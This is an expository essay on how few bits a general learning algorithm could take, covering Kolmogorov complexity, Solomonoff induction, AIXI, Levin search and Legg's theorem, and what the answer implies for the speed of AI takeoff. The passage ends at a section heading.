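# How short a general learning algorithm could be, and what that implies for AI takeoff

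## What the question is, and how the length of a learner is measured

A general learner is a procedure that can acquire many skills it was not built with. The human brain is the standard example. A newborn cannot read, drive or do algebra, but most adults have learned to do some of these. The equivalent in artificial intelligence (AI) is a learning algorithm, which is software that turns data or experience into skill. Researchers have long disagreed about how complicated such an algorithm has to be. One view, the short core hypothesis, is that general intelligence depends on a learner that takes few bits to write down, so a few pages of code would be enough. The opposite view is that there is no such core, and intelligence is a large collection of separate tricks and facts.

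Forecasters care about the answer because they use it to infer whether AI progress will be sudden. *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI*, AI Impacts' review of arguments about artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that matches people across most mental work), calls this the "one algorithm" argument. The argument is that a simple technology may take few steps to discover, perhaps one, and if it is also valuable, each step may bring a great deal of progress. If nobody has the algorithm yet, its discovery could cause a jump, but if deep learning (the training of large neural networks) already is the algorithm, what remains is mostly to accumulate hardware, which would more naturally give continuous progress. AI Impacts finds the argument weak because people have invented many simple things, yet large jumps have been rare.

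The question has become more pressing. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast in November that a "superhuman AI researcher" will likely arrive during 2027 unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. The term means, roughly, AI so good that a company would rather have it and no human researchers than the world's best human team and no AI. Naam (2026) takes the sceptical side in *Where’s the “intelligence explosion”?*. Such forecasts differ partly over how much algorithms can still improve, and the length of the learner bears on that.

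### The learner and the trained model

Suppose a company trains a language model with 70 billion weights, the adjustable numbers in a neural network. At two bytes each, the weights fill 140 gigabytes. The training script, which might fill 20 kilobytes, sets up the network, feeds in text, and adjusts the weights after each batch so that the network predicts the text a little better. The script is the learner, and the file of weights it produces is the trained model, which holds the skill gained in training. No programmer wrote any of the trained model, which in this example is seven million times as long as the learner.

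The claim that intelligence is simple can therefore be true of the script but false of the weights. Arguments from the small size of the human genome are also about the learner, since nobody thinks the genome contains what an adult knows.

However, the figure of 20 kilobytes leaves out the matrix arithmetic libraries, programming language interpreter and operating system that the script needs to run. To say how long a learner is, one has to specify which supporting code is not counted.

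### Kolmogorov complexity

The standard measure comes from the mathematician Andrei Kolmogorov, who published it in Russian in 1965; the English version is Kolmogorov (1968), in *Three Approaches to the Quantitative Definition of Information*. Ray Solomonoff and Gregory Chaitin reached similar ideas independently in the same decade. In modern notation,

$$K(x) = \min\{|p| : U(p) = x\}.$$

Here x is a string of bits, U is a fixed universal computer (one that can run any program), p is a program and |p| is its length in bits. K(x), the complexity of x, is the length of the shortest program that makes U print x and stop. A string of a million alternating zeros and ones has a very low complexity because a short loop prints it. A record of a million coin flips almost certainly has a complexity of about a million bits. *Dialectics for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) states that at least a fraction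 1 − 2<sup>−c</sup> of n-bit strings have a complexity of at least n − c. With c = 10, fewer than one string in a thousand has a description more than ten bits shorter than itself. Because short descriptions are rare, a claim that an object has one needs support.

A learner is a program, and what matters about it is what it does. Legg, in *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?*, therefore defines the complexity of a predictor as the length of the shortest program that computes the same function, so comments and clumsy coding do not add to it. The short core hypothesis is looser because it allows any function that learns well enough. The relevant length is that of the shortest program that computes any such function.

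The definition depends on U, which looks like a serious defect, because a program that is short in one language may be long in another. The invariance theorem limits the damage. For any two suitable universal computers U and V there is a constant c such that, for every x,

$$|K_U(x) - K_V(x)| \le c.$$

The proof uses an interpreter for V that runs on U. If this interpreter is placed in front of the shortest program for x on V, U will print x. So K on U exceeds K on V by at most about the length of the interpreter, and the same argument works with the two computers exchanged. Ferbus-Zanda and Grigorieff (2008), in *Kolmogorov Complexity in perspective*, get an overhead of twice the interpreter's length plus one bit, because the computer must be able to detect where the interpreter ends and the program begins. The theorem is limited to "suitable" computers because some universal computers are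 wasteful. Vitányi (2020), in *How incomputable is Kolmogorov complexity?*, describes one that responds properly only to programs written out twice in a row. This doubles every complexity, so no constant can bound the difference. Mathematicians call computers without such waste optimal.

The constant does not grow with x, so it hardly matters for long objects. Kolmogorov meant the theorem for such objects and gave the text of *War and Peace* as an example. He guessed that reasonable choices of computer would lead to estimates that differ by hundreds of bits rather than tens of thousands.

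A learner may be much shorter than *War and Peace*. A 20-kilobyte script has 160,000 bits, so a few hundred bits either way matter little. But an ordinary Python interpreter takes up megabytes, and counting it would make the total many times longer than the script. An interpreter with only the operations that the learner uses would be far smaller, though someone would have to build it to find out how small. The choice of computer can also make any learner look short. For any learner, however long, we can define a computer that runs it on reading the single bit 0 and treats whatever follows a 1 as an ordinary program. This computer satisfies the invariance theorem, and on it the learner is one bit long. Calling a learner short is therefore informative only if the computer was not designed around that learner. Vitányi raises a similar objection to experiments that estimate the complexity of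 very short strings, because the values are below about 20 bits and the additive constant that the experimenters ignore is much larger than 100.

Another problem with K is that no program can compute it. If one could, a slightly longer program could go through all strings in order, compute the complexity of each, and print the first whose complexity exceeds a billion bits. If that program were shorter than a billion bits, it would have printed a string that no program of its length can print, which is a contradiction. If it were longer, a higher threshold would lead to the same contradiction, because writing a larger number adds only a few bits to the program.

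K can still be approximated from above. Vitányi describes a procedure that runs every program up to roughly the length of x for a limited number of steps, records the shortest that has printed x so far, and then raises the limit. The estimate never rises, and after a finite number of steps it equals K(x). But no general test can show that it has reached K(x), since a shorter program may still be running. No comparable procedure approximates K from below. Under Chaitin's theorem, which Ferbus-Zanda and Grigorieff present, a sound system of axioms can prove that a string has complexity greater than n only for n up to some fixed limit, although infinitely many such statements are true beyond it.

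This makes upper bounds on the length of the shortest learner easier to establish than lower bounds. Every working system gives an upper bound, because the shortest learner at least as good as that system cannot be longer than its code. A working system of a million bits is therefore consistent with a core of a thousand bits. Showing that the shortest learner must be long requires a special argument about a particular class of learners.

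### Bits of code, bits of data, amount of computation

A learner needs data and computation as well as code, and K leaves out how long a program takes to run. Kolmogorov called this an important disadvantage. Some objects can be produced by very short programs, but only through computations of "thoroughly unreal duration". He hoped to study a variant that also limits the difficulty of the computation.

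Conditional complexity lets us leave the data out of the count. K(y|z) is the length of the shortest program that outputs y when it is given z as input. Let y be the 140 gigabytes of weights and z the training text, together with the random numbers that the training run used. If the run is exactly repeatable, K(y|z) is no more than the length of the script and the software under it, because running the script again reproduces the weights. In that sense the weights need little code, though producing them takes a lot of data and computation.

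The length of a learner and the resources it needs can trade off against each other, as extreme cases show. A table with a stored answer to every question needs almost no computation but an enormous amount of storage. Solomonoff induction, which predicts by weighing every program that fits the data, has a very short definition, but no computer can carry it out. Calling a learner "simple" is therefore not very informative unless we also know how much data and computation it needs.

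The usual measure of the third requirement is training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (floating-point operations, or FLOP) used to train a model. AI Impacts distinguishes it from the computation used to search for a good design beforehand and to run the finished system afterwards. It supposes that the search takes much more computation than the training, and the training much more than the running. This is one reason for concern about compute overhang, which is existing computing power beyond what a newly found algorithm needs.

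### Takeoff and discontinuity

Takeoff is the passage from AI of roughly human ability to AI far beyond it. Alignment Forum's *AI Takeoff* adds that the later AI is capable enough to control the fate of civilization. *Distinguishing definitions of takeoff* collects many of the ways writers measure its speed. The philosopher Nick Bostrom uses clock time, with a fast takeoff lasting minutes, hours or days, a moderate one months or years, and a slow one decades or centuries. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, uses world economic output. He calls takeoff slow if output doubles over some complete four-year interval before it first doubles within one year, and fast otherwise. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, measures from an earlier point, when AI can readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks by economic value, until it can automate 100%. A three-year takeoff would be moderate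 by Bostrom's definition and could well be fast by Christiano's. Clock time is the simplest of these measures, and "fast" and "slow" refer to it here unless otherwise stated.

AI Impacts defines a discontinuity as an advance that pushes some measure of progress substantially above what the past trend predicted. It measures the size of a discontinuity by how many years the same gain would have taken at the earlier rate of progress. Ratings of chess programs jumped by a bit over five years of progress in 2007. Jumps of more than ten years seem to be rare. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) found ten events in the history of technology that were worth more than a century of earlier progress on at least one measure, and 53 smaller or less robust ones.

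A takeoff can be fast without any discontinuity. If AI speeds up AI research, each step may come only a little sooner than the last, and progress may still become very fast. Conversely, AI could jump from poor to mediocre and still have a long way to go. Under the short core hypothesis, a jump would come from finding the core, while a fast takeoff would require further improvements to come easily once AI is at human level.

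### Einsteins or a Swiss army knife

*How Intelligible is Intelligence?* (Salamon, Rayhawk and Kramár, 2010) proposes that many disputes about the future of AI depend at least partly on one unknown, the "intelligibility of intelligence". Intelligibility is high if a few simple principles, like those of physics, are enough to derive efficient algorithms for general intelligence, and low if such algorithms can only be a collection of special cases.

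For the first pole, Salamon and colleagues cite John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI research, who remarked that human-level AI might require 1.7 Einsteins, 2 Maxwells, 5 Faradays and 0.3 of a Manhattan Project, with the project coming after the conceptual breakthroughs. Guillén Torres, in *The True Father of Artificial Intelligence*, dates the remark to 1978. Salamon and colleagues take it to mean that the critical part of intelligence would fit into a compact theory, like special relativity. In lecture slides decades later, McCarthy (2004) denied that bigger neural nets or computers a thousand times faster would be enough, and still thought fundamental new ideas were most likely necessary. Bigger neural nets have since achieved a good deal more than that answer suggests.

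At the other extreme, the evolutionary psychologists Leda Cosmides and John Tooby see the mind as a "swiss army knife" of specialized solutions, which evolution added one at a time to fit people to their environment. If they are right, AI should advance as researchers accumulate techniques for one domain after another.

Salamon and colleagues argue that AI would develop quite differently depending on how intelligible intelligence is. If it is highly intelligible, human-level AI should come through a conceptual breakthrough, and so without much warning. Neuroscientists who understand why the brain works could share the principle before anyone can copy a whole brain into software. Superhuman AI would be much better than people at designing still better algorithms, so growth past the human level might be rather sudden. People might also understand such designs well enough to show that they are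 safe. If intelligence is much less intelligible, development should be gradual and rely on black boxes and on heuristics copied from the brain, and the results would be too complicated for proofs or advance control.

Their evidence leans modestly towards the first pole. Brain size correlates with intelligence within humans, within rats and across species, as one would expect if evolution could increase intelligence by adding more copies of existing structures. Complex learning also evolved separately in cephalopods, crows, parrots, elephants and primates. Neither pattern would be likely if intelligence were like a phone book, because no simple edit to the first half of a phone book produces the numbers in the second. They call this evidence extremely preliminary, and the point about brain size is weaker than it looks, because it suggests that more of the same structure helps without showing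 that the structure itself takes few bits to describe.

A larger difficulty is that the framing ties brevity to transparency. A person can read the example language model's script in an afternoon, but nobody can read its weights. The learner could therefore be as compact as McCarthy hoped and still produce the black boxes that Salamon and colleagues associate with the opposite case. *Is General Intelligence “Compact”?* separates brevity from a second property, not being a composite of many narrow methods. AIXI, a theoretical agent based on Solomonoff induction, may have a low Kolmogorov complexity without being "compact" in this sense. The essay, which its author labels exploratory, ties takeoff speed to the second property. Takeoff should be considerably faster if one method serves all domains, because an improvement in one domain then carries over to the rest, which it would not do if each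 domain needed its own method.

Salamon and colleagues give one firm example of a short learner. Some general-purpose learning algorithms, as the data grow without limit, predict any source at least as well as any other computable predictor. These algorithms fit easily in 100 lines of Python if the computer running them is infinitely powerful.

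## Very short learners that need too much computation

The best known of these algorithms is Solomonoff induction, which Ray Solomonoff proposed in 1964. It predicts the next symbol of a sequence from the symbols so far. Many learning problems fit this form. Hutter (2007) points out in *On Universal Prediction and Bayesian Confirmation* that even classification does. The sequence lists each example followed by its label, and the algorithm predicts the label that comes after the newest example.

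### Solomonoff induction

Suppose we feed a universal computer U a random program by flipping a coin for each bit. The Solomonoff prior M(x) is the probability that the output starts with the string x:

$$M(x) = \sum_{p\,:\,U(p)=x*} 2^{-|p|}.$$

The sum runs over the programs p whose output starts with x, leaving out those that only add bits to a shorter program that already prints x. A particular program of |p| bits comes up with probability 2<sup>−|p|</sup>, so one 10-bit program weighs as much as 1,024 programs of 20 bits. The learner predicts that the next bit is 1 with probability M(x1)/M(x). Its only other step, when the next bit arrives, is to drop the programs that printed something else from the sum, while the others keep their weights.

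It works because one program that prints the sequence is enough to keep M(x) from getting too small. If that program has K bits, it alone contributes 2<sup>−K</sup> to M(x), however long x becomes. M(x) is also the product of the probabilities that the predictor gave to each bit in turn, so it at least halves whenever the predictor gives the correct next bit a probability of one half or less. This can happen at most K times, or M(x) would fall below 2<sup>−K</sup>. For example, if a 1,000-bit program prints the binary digits of pi, the predictor will make at most 1,000 such mistakes, however many digits it predicts.

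Many sources involve chance, and then the best that a predictor can do is to match the true probabilities. Let μ be the true source, which may be any probability distribution that a program can compute, and K(μ) its Kolmogorov complexity. Hutter (2003), in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, presents Solomonoff's result for this case, which in slightly simplified notation is

$$\sum_{t=1}^{\infty} \mathbf{E}\left[\big(M(0\,|\,x_{<t})-\mu(0\,|\,x_{<t})\big)^2\right] \;\le\; \frac{\ln 2}{2}\,K(\mu) + c.$$

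The left side is the sum, over all time steps, of the expected squared differences between the predicted and the true probability of a 0. For a source of 1,000 bits, the total is at most about 347 plus a constant c that does not depend on the source. An infinite sum can stay finite only if its terms shrink towards zero, so the predictions converge to the true probabilities.

A related result shows that built-in knowledge saves a learner little data. *Solomonoff Induction* (Sterkenburg 2026) measures errors by log loss, where a predictor that gave probability q to what then happened loses −log<sub>2</sub> q bits. A predictor that mixes many others loses in total at most −log<sub>2</sub> w bits more than any one of them, where w is that one's weight in the mixture. In Solomonoff's mixture, a predictor that takes b bits to write down has a weight of at least about 2<sup>−b</sup>. So if engineers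 write a million bits of expert knowledge into a rival predictor, its total loss can never be more than about a million bits, or 125 kilobytes, below that of Solomonoff induction, however long the sequence gets. That is very little compared with the text on which companies train language models.

Background reading reduces the gap further. Hutter notes that if the predictor first reads some text z, K(μ|z) roughly takes the place of K(μ) in the bound. By the same reasoning, if the training run of the language model with 70 billion weights is exactly repeatable, a Solomonoff predictor that had read the same training text would afterwards do worse than the trained model by no more than roughly the length of the training script and the software it runs on. The 140 gigabytes of weights would make prediction practical to compute but give the trained model almost no advantage in accuracy.

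No amount of computation is enough to run Solomonoff induction exactly, because M, like K, is incomputable. We can only approximate M(x) from below. However, a prediction is a ratio of two such numbers, and Sterkenburg proves that the ratio can't be approximated in even this one-sided way, so more computation may make the approximation worse before it improves. A diagonal argument also shows that no computable predictor succeeds on all computable sequences.

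Sterkenburg doubts the claim, often made by advocates of Solomonoff induction, that it justifies Occam's razor, the principle of preferring simple explanations. Convergence requires only that every possible source has some positive weight, and many weightings satisfy that without resembling a preference for short programs. Two choices of universal computer can also assign very different probabilities to the same short sequence. These objections concern which hypotheses the learner gives more weight to when data are scarce, not how short the learner is.

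### AIXI

Prediction alone does not make an agent, so Hutter extended the theory to actions. In cycle k the agent takes an action a<sub>k</sub> and receives a percept e<sub>k</sub>, which consists of an observation and a reward r<sub>k</sub>. The agent called AIXI chooses

$$a_k = \arg\max_{a_k}\sum_{e_k}\;\cdots\;\max_{a_m}\sum_{e_m}\,\big(r_k+\dots+r_m\big)\sum_{q\,:\,q(a_{1:m})=e_{1:m}}2^{-|q|}.$$

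The formula is easiest to read from the right. Each q is a program that simulates a possible environment by turning actions into percepts. The last sum gives the weight of all environments that fit both the history so far and one imagined future up to cycle m, the agent's planning horizon. AIXI multiplies this weight by the rewards in that future. The alternating sums and maxima then average over what the environment might do, on the assumption that the agent will choose its later actions in the same way. The formula has almost nothing to adjust apart from the horizon and the choice of universal computer.

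The guarantees for agents are weaker than those for prediction. In Hutter's example, the first action leads either to heaven, with a reward of 1 for ever, or to hell, with a reward of 0 for ever, and two environments differ only in which action leads where. Both environments are very simple, but no agent can do well in both, because it has to choose before it has any evidence about which one it is in. So no bound based on K(μ) alone can hold for agents. Hutter expects AIXI to be "universally optimal" but doesn't prove it. He proves the weaker result that no other policy does at least as well as AIXI in every environment and better in at least one.

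A less artificial case is a robot whose battery goes flat before it has learned to recharge. Hutter accepts that such a robot needs some abilities from the start, and adds that these "may not be that rudimentary at all". A learner that can die therefore needs extra bits to specify those abilities.

Another of Hutter's examples shows that a task can require little data but a lot of computation. RSA is an encryption method whose public key is the product of two large prime numbers. A short program can decrypt any message by finding the two primes and then applying the ordinary decryption rule, so AIXI would need few examples to learn decryption. Finding the primes is extremely slow for large keys, but AIXI's definition places no limit on computation.

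### Levin search

The simplest way to put a general method on a real computer is due to Leonid Levin, who published it in 1973. It applies to problems whose answers are quick to check. Finding the factors of a number is an example, since anyone can multiply the proposed factors and compare. Levin search runs all programs in parallel and gives each program p a share 2<sup>−|p|</sup> of the time. One version works in phases:

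```
input: a problem x and a quick test for answers
for i = 1, 2, 3, ...
    for every program p with |p| <= i
        run p on x for 2^(i - |p|) steps
        if p prints an answer that passes the test
            print the answer and stop
```

A suitable coding ensures that no program is the beginning of another, so the shares add up to at most one. A program p that solves the problem in T steps, including the check, and receives a share 2<sup>−|p|</sup> of the time will finish after about 2<sup>|p|</sup> × T steps in total. *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems* (Hutter, 2002) gives this bound for Levin search. As the problems get harder, T grows but the factor 2<sup>|p|</sup> stays the same, so Levin search is as fast as the best program for the problem, up to a constant factor.

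The problem is the constant. Suppose the shortest good solution runs for a million steps, and the computer performs 10<sup>18</sup> steps a second, roughly the speed of an exascale supercomputer. The computing time then depends on the solution's length as follows.

| Length of the solution | Steps needed | Time |
|---|---|---|
| 40 bits | about 10<sup>18</sup> | 1 second |
| 60 bits | about 10<sup>24</sup> | 13 days |
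| 80 bits | about 10<sup>30</sup> | 38,000 years |
| 100 bits | about 10<sup>36</sup> | 40 billion years |

A hundred bits is about a dozen typed characters. Finding the 160,000-bit training script by Levin search would take longer than running the script by a factor with more than 48,000 digits. Faster computers barely help, since a machine a thousand times faster could find programs only ten bits longer in the same time.

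Levin search also needs a quick way to test whether an answer is correct. Hutter points out that multiplying matrices and learning from rewards are not problems of this kind. For matrices, checking an answer takes about as long as computing it by the best known methods, and the search would have to check a vast number of answers.

### Adding proofs

For problems without a quick test, Hutter replaced the test with mathematical proof. AIXItl is a computable version of AIXI with a limit l on the length of the programs that it considers and a limit t on their running time per cycle. It also has a limit on the length of proofs. Its steps, according to Hutter, are these:

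1. Generate every string of the permitted proof length, and keep those that prove of some program that it never overstates the reward it can expect.
2. Discard the programs longer than l.
3. In each cycle, let every remaining program run for t steps. Each proposes an action and an estimate of future reward.
4. Take the action with the highest estimate, observe the result, and return to step 3.

The proofs prevent a useless program from being selected every cycle by outputting an enormous reward estimate. With this safeguard, AIXItl is at least as good, by a measure based on these estimates, as any program within the limits that has a short enough proof. Hutter concludes that if some program of length l and speed t outperforms people, AIXItl will too, apart from a very large constant factor in time.

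Each cycle takes on the order of 2<sup>l</sup> × t steps, and with l = 1,000, 2<sup>l</sup> is about 10<sup>301</sup>. Checking the proofs beforehand takes far longer, since a proof about a program is usually much longer than the program. AIXItl can also miss a good program if it is hard to prove that the program is good. Doubling the permitted program length or running time, however, adds only about one bit to AIXItl's own code, because only the number that sets the limit changes.

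Hutter's algorithm for all well-defined problems removes the multiplicative factor. Its input is a formal specification of what to compute, which may be a slow program that computes it. Three processes then run side by side. One of them uses 10% of the time to go through all proofs in order, looking for programs that provably meet the specification within a provable time bound. Another 10% goes to calculating those time bounds for the input at hand. The remaining 80% goes to running the program that currently has the best bound. For any program p that provably solves the problem within time t<sub>p</sub>(x), Hutter shows that the total time is at most

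$$5\,t_p(x) + d_p\cdot \mathrm{time}_{t_p}(x) + c_p,$$

where the middle term is the cost of calculating the time bound. The 5 comes from the schedule. The algorithm runs the best program for 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on steps, starting again each time in case a better one has turned up. This wastes at most a factor of four, and four divided by 80% is five.

Matrix multiplication is an example. The standard method takes about 2n<sup>3</sup> steps to multiply two n × n matrices, and a faster one takes a number of steps proportional to n<sup>2.81</sup>. Nobody knows whether a method proportional to n<sup>2</sup> log n exists. If one does, and it can be proved correct and that fast, then Hutter's algorithm already multiplies large enough matrices in at most five times the time that method would take, even though no human has discovered the method.

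"Large enough" can mean extremely large, because the constant c<sub>p</sub> grows as two to the power of the length of the proof. A proof of only 1,000 bits would make it more than 10<sup>300</sup> steps. Jürgen Schmidhuber, in whose group Hutter worked, reports in *Optimal Ordered Problem Solver* that the factor of 5 can be reduced to arbitrarily close to 1. But he regards both this algorithm and Levin search as largely academic, because constants beyond 2<sup>500</sup> "do not even make sense within this universe".

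### How short these learners are

Salamon and colleagues' 100 lines of Python would come to about 32,000 bits at 40 characters a line, not counting the interpreter. A language with only a few operations gives a better idea of the minimum length.

John Tromp's binary lambda calculus is such a language. Lambda calculus has only variables, functions and the application of one expression to another, and Tromp's version writes all of these in bits. *Binary Lambda Calculus and Combinatory Logic* (Tromp, 2006) uses the language to obtain concrete upper bounds on program size and gives very compact interpreters. The International Obfuscated C Code Contest hosts an interpreter for the language that takes 650 bytes in C, or 5,200 bits. The interpreter takes 232 bits, or 29 bytes, when written in binary lambda calculus itself. It is among the smallest published universal programs, meaning programs that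 can run any other program.

Levin search mostly needs an interpreter. It also needs a loop that lists programs and divides time among them, and a test for solutions to the problem. Even if the loop took several times as many bits as the interpreter, the total would be only one or two thousand bits, about a hundredth of the length of the example training script. AIXItl and the algorithm for all well-defined problems would be longer because they also need axioms and a proof checker.

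A language in which everything is a function suits interpreters, and the difference between 232 and 5,200 bits shows how much the choice of language matters for programs this short. But Tromp did not design the language around a particular learner. It seems safe to say that a fully general learner fits into a few thousand bits.

### No free lunch

The no-free-lunch theorems appear to rule out general learners altogether. *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011) gives a simple version for classification. A learner sees the correct labels of some objects and must guess those of the rest. If we average over all possible labellings, counting each equally, every learner has the same error rate on the unseen labels as random guessing.

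An example with eight objects, each labelled yes or no, shows why. There are 256 possible labellings. After the learner has seen seven labels, two labellings remain, one with a yes for the eighth object and one with a no. They count equally, so the seven labels give no information about the eighth, and any guess is wrong half the time. Many people conclude that a learner can succeed only if its designers build in knowledge of a particular domain.

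Lattimore and Hutter reply that the average should weight problems by the Solomonoff prior, which gives structured problems more weight, rather than count all labellings equally. Under a uniform average, green is as likely as blue tomorrow even if the sky has been blue for a thousand years. Nearly all labellings of a large set are as random as coin flips, and a learner is not defective because it fails to predict them. Lattimore and Hutter do not regard the Solomonoff prior as knowledge of any one domain, because it includes every kind of structure that a program can express.

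With these weights, some learner does better than random guessing, at least for two labels and a large set of objects of which only a fixed number are unseen. Lattimore and Hutter prove this with a very modest learner that answers yes whenever all the labels so far have been yes, and does no worse than chance on the other problems. It has a small advantage because the labelling in which every object gets a yes is so simple that its weight stays above some fixed level no matter how many objects there are. They call the result "extremely weak" and doubt that even the best learner would do well without good training data. Solomonoff's bound does not help much here, since it limits the total number of errors but not when they occur, and in classification all of them may come after the feedback has ended.

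Sterkenburg accepts less of the reply, arguing that every learner that can actually run has some bias that helps on certain problems and hurts on others, so in practice one still has to ask which biases suit which data. Salamon and colleagues make the compatible point that if one kind of intelligence is useful for many tasks, those tasks must have some regularity in common.

A general learner can still be short. The theorems show that it must favour some problems over others, but a preference for short programs takes very few bits to state. A more specialised bias may take more bits, but by the log-loss bound it can save an ideal learner only about as many bits of data as it takes to write down. The right bias may help a learner with limited computation much more.

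### Practical approximations

Several groups have tried to turn these definitions into working systems. Hutter reports that Schmidhuber and colleagues used Levin search successfully on some fairly difficult machine learning problems in the 1990s, though it had to be "handled with care". Levin search works only when the solutions are very short.

Around 2010 Joel Veness and colleagues built MC-AIXI, a scaled-down AIXI. It mixes small prediction trees that look back over a limited number of bits, rather than all programs, and it samples possible futures at random instead of adding up all of them. MC-AIXI learned tic-tac-toe, a three-card form of poker and a reduced version of Pac-Man without being given the rules. These are tiny problems by current standards. Using small trees made the computation feasible, but it also meant that MC-AIXI was no longer universal, because such trees cannot represent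 many simple patterns.

In *Learning Universal Predictors* (2024), Jordi Grau-Moya and colleagues ran random programs on a universal computer, with a limit on the number of steps, and trained neural networks to predict the output. A network that learned this task perfectly would reproduce Solomonoff's mixture up to the step limit. Larger networks came closer, and what they learned carried over to some other prediction tasks. The procedure for generating the data has a very short description, but getting a usable predictor from the data took an ordinary training run and produced a large set of weights.

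Ordinary networks may already favor simple functions. In a 2025 experiment that Sterkenburg discusses, Chris Mingard and colleagues set a network's weights at random and looked at which true-or-false function it computed. Functions that a standard compression method can describe briefly came up much more often, with the frequency roughly halving for each extra bit of compressed length. If real data have the same kind of simplicity, this could help explain why trained networks do well on examples they have not seen.

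Sterkenburg finds the result interesting but thinks the comparison with Solomonoff induction adds little. Any computable predictor counts as an approximation of Solomonoff induction under some choice of universal computer and limit on computation. And any approximation that can run loses the guarantee of success on every computable source, which was the reason to approximate Solomonoff induction. This objection to the comparison seems right, but it doesn't affect the finding that networks favour a particular kind of simplicity, which people measured with a compressor they had not designed for the purpose.

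### What a longer program buys

The running time of Levin search suggests why a practical learner might have to be long. If someone supplies the first 60 bits of the 100-bit solution, the search has to find only the other 40, and the time falls from 40 billion years to about a second. Each correct bit supplied in advance halves the search time. A programmer who adds a useful method to a learner is storing the result of a search the learner would otherwise have to do.

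Another theorem in Hutter's paper seems to imply that a short program can also be fast, but only on large inputs. When his algorithm is given the shortest program that provably computes some function as its specification, the two together are only a fixed number of bits longer than that program, and on large inputs they take at most about five times as long as the fastest provable method. A longer program can save only a finite number of steps, but that number may be greater than 10<sup>300</sup>, so the theorem is compatible with every program fast enough to use being much longer than the shortest one.

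Hutter thinks that in theory a few formulas can capture intelligence, because AIXI is simple and seems to do everything required, though many AI researchers believe intelligence is too complicated for that. In practice, he expects designers to need special-purpose methods from the beginning, probably many of them. He also raises the more serious possibility that evolution, which carried out an enormous amount of computation, may have stored results in our genes that guide human reasoning and that even a cleverly designed short algorithm could not work out again in reasonable time. If so, nobody could derive an efficient algorithm from a simple definition of intelligence.

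Salamon and colleagues point out that the existence of Solomonoff induction does not show whether equally general algorithms can run on realistic hardware, or whether those that can are simple. A general learner can be written in at most a few thousand bits if there is no limit on its computation. We don't yet know how many more bits it would need to be efficient.

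## Why a short computable learner cannot predict everything

Solomonoff induction is short and universal, but no program can carry it out exactly. In 2006 Shane Legg proved that no learner that runs on a computer can be almost as short and general. A program that can learn every sequence up to a given complexity must itself be about that complex, even with unlimited time, memory and data. Whether this means that powerful AI cannot have a short core, as some people conclude, depends on which sequences a short learner fails on.

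### What counts as learning a sequence

In Legg's paper, a predictor is a program that reads any finite string of bits and, after a finite time, outputs a single bit as its guess of the next one. The sequences go on for ever, and each is computable, which means that some program prints it bit by bit. The length of the shortest such program is the sequence's complexity, K(ω). A predictor p can learn to predict ω = x<sub>1</sub>x<sub>2</sub>x<sub>3</sub>… if there is a number m such that

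$$p(x_1 x_2\dots x_n) = x_{n+1}\quad\text{for every } n \ge m.$$

The predictor may make any number of mistakes at first, as long as it eventually stops making them, and nobody has to know when it has stopped.

By this definition, simple predictors can learn very complex sequences. Legg's example is a random string followed by endless zeros. If the random string has a billion bits, the sequence has a complexity of about a billion bits. A program that always predicts 0 still learns it, because it makes no mistakes after the random part. A slightly longer program can learn every sequence that repeats one block forever, however long and random the block is.

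Every computable sequence has a predictor that is hardly more complex than the sequence itself. This predictor contains the program for the sequence, counts the bits it has read, and runs the program to get the next bit. It is useless for most other sequences, so its existence does not show that a single predictor can learn them all.

### The sequence that defeats a given predictor

For any predictor p, the following program prints a sequence on which p is always wrong:

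```
s = the empty string
repeat for ever:
    b = p(s)
    print 1 - b and add it to the end of s
```

Suppose p guesses whichever bit has been more common so far, and 0 if they are tied. Its first guess is 0, so the program prints 1. Now 1 is more common, so p guesses 1 and the program prints 0. That makes a tie, so p guesses 0 and the program prints 1. The result is 101010…, a simple pattern that p gets wrong every time. We could add a rule for alternating bits, but a different sequence would defeat the improved predictor. Learning from its mistakes does not help p either, because the program runs p with everything p has learned so far.

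Predictors that output probabilities have the same problem. The program can simulate p to estimate its probabilities, then print the bit that is less likely according to p, so p never does noticeably better than a coin flip.

The program consists of p and a few extra lines. If we replace p with the shortest program that computes the same function, the defeating sequence ω<sub>p</sub> satisfies

$$K(\omega_p) \le K(p) + c,$$

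where c is roughly the length of the extra lines and is the same for every predictor. So each predictor fails on a sequence hardly more complex than itself, and sometimes on a much simpler one.

### Why a predictor of all simple sequences must be long

Legg's main theorem follows in two steps. Suppose p can learn every sequence of complexity up to n. It can't learn ω<sub>p</sub>, so the complexity of ω<sub>p</sub> must be greater than n. But that complexity is at most K(p) + c, and therefore

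$$K(p) > n - c.$$

Legg also shows that a predictor of little more than n bits is enough. Some programs of up to n bits print an infinite sequence, while others stop or get stuck after printing a few bits. Let h be the number of programs that go on for ever. The predictor has h built in, and after reading k bits it does the following:

1. Run all programs of up to n bits in parallel until h of them have each printed k + 1 bits.
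2. Among those h programs, keep the ones whose first k bits match what the predictor has read.
3. Output bit k + 1 of the first remaining program, in a fixed order, or a fixed bit if none remains.

Without h, the predictor would have no way to determine when to stop waiting in the first step. A program that has printed nothing for a trillion steps might still print another bit, and no general method can determine whether it will. Using h guarantees that the wait ends. While k is small, the h programs may include some that will later get stuck, but once k is large enough, only the programs that go on forever can have printed that much. Those programs print finitely many different sequences, so a long enough beginning distinguishes the sequences from one another.

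A list marking each program as endless or not would need about 2<sup>n+1</sup> bits, but the count h needs only about n + 1. Marking where the number ends brings the total to n + 1 + 2 log<sub>2</sub>(n + 1) bits, plus some fixed code. For n = 8,000,000, that is about 47 bits more than n, plus the fixed code.

The theorem also implies that no short program can compute h from n, since replacing the stored number with that program would give a predictor shorter than the theorem allows. Nearly all the bits in this predictor are therefore information about which programs keep running, rather than facts about the world or useful skills.

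The theorem leaves open whether each sequence has its own short predictor. Legg shows that some do not. Consider a program that runs all predictors shorter than n bits and always follows the one with the fewest mistakes so far. Now take the sequence in which each bit is the opposite of what this program predicts. At every step, at least one of the leading predictors is wrong. Because there are only finitely many predictors, each must eventually make more mistakes than any fixed limit, so none can learn the sequence. The sequence has a complexity of only about n.

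### Why nobody can prove that a predictor is powerful

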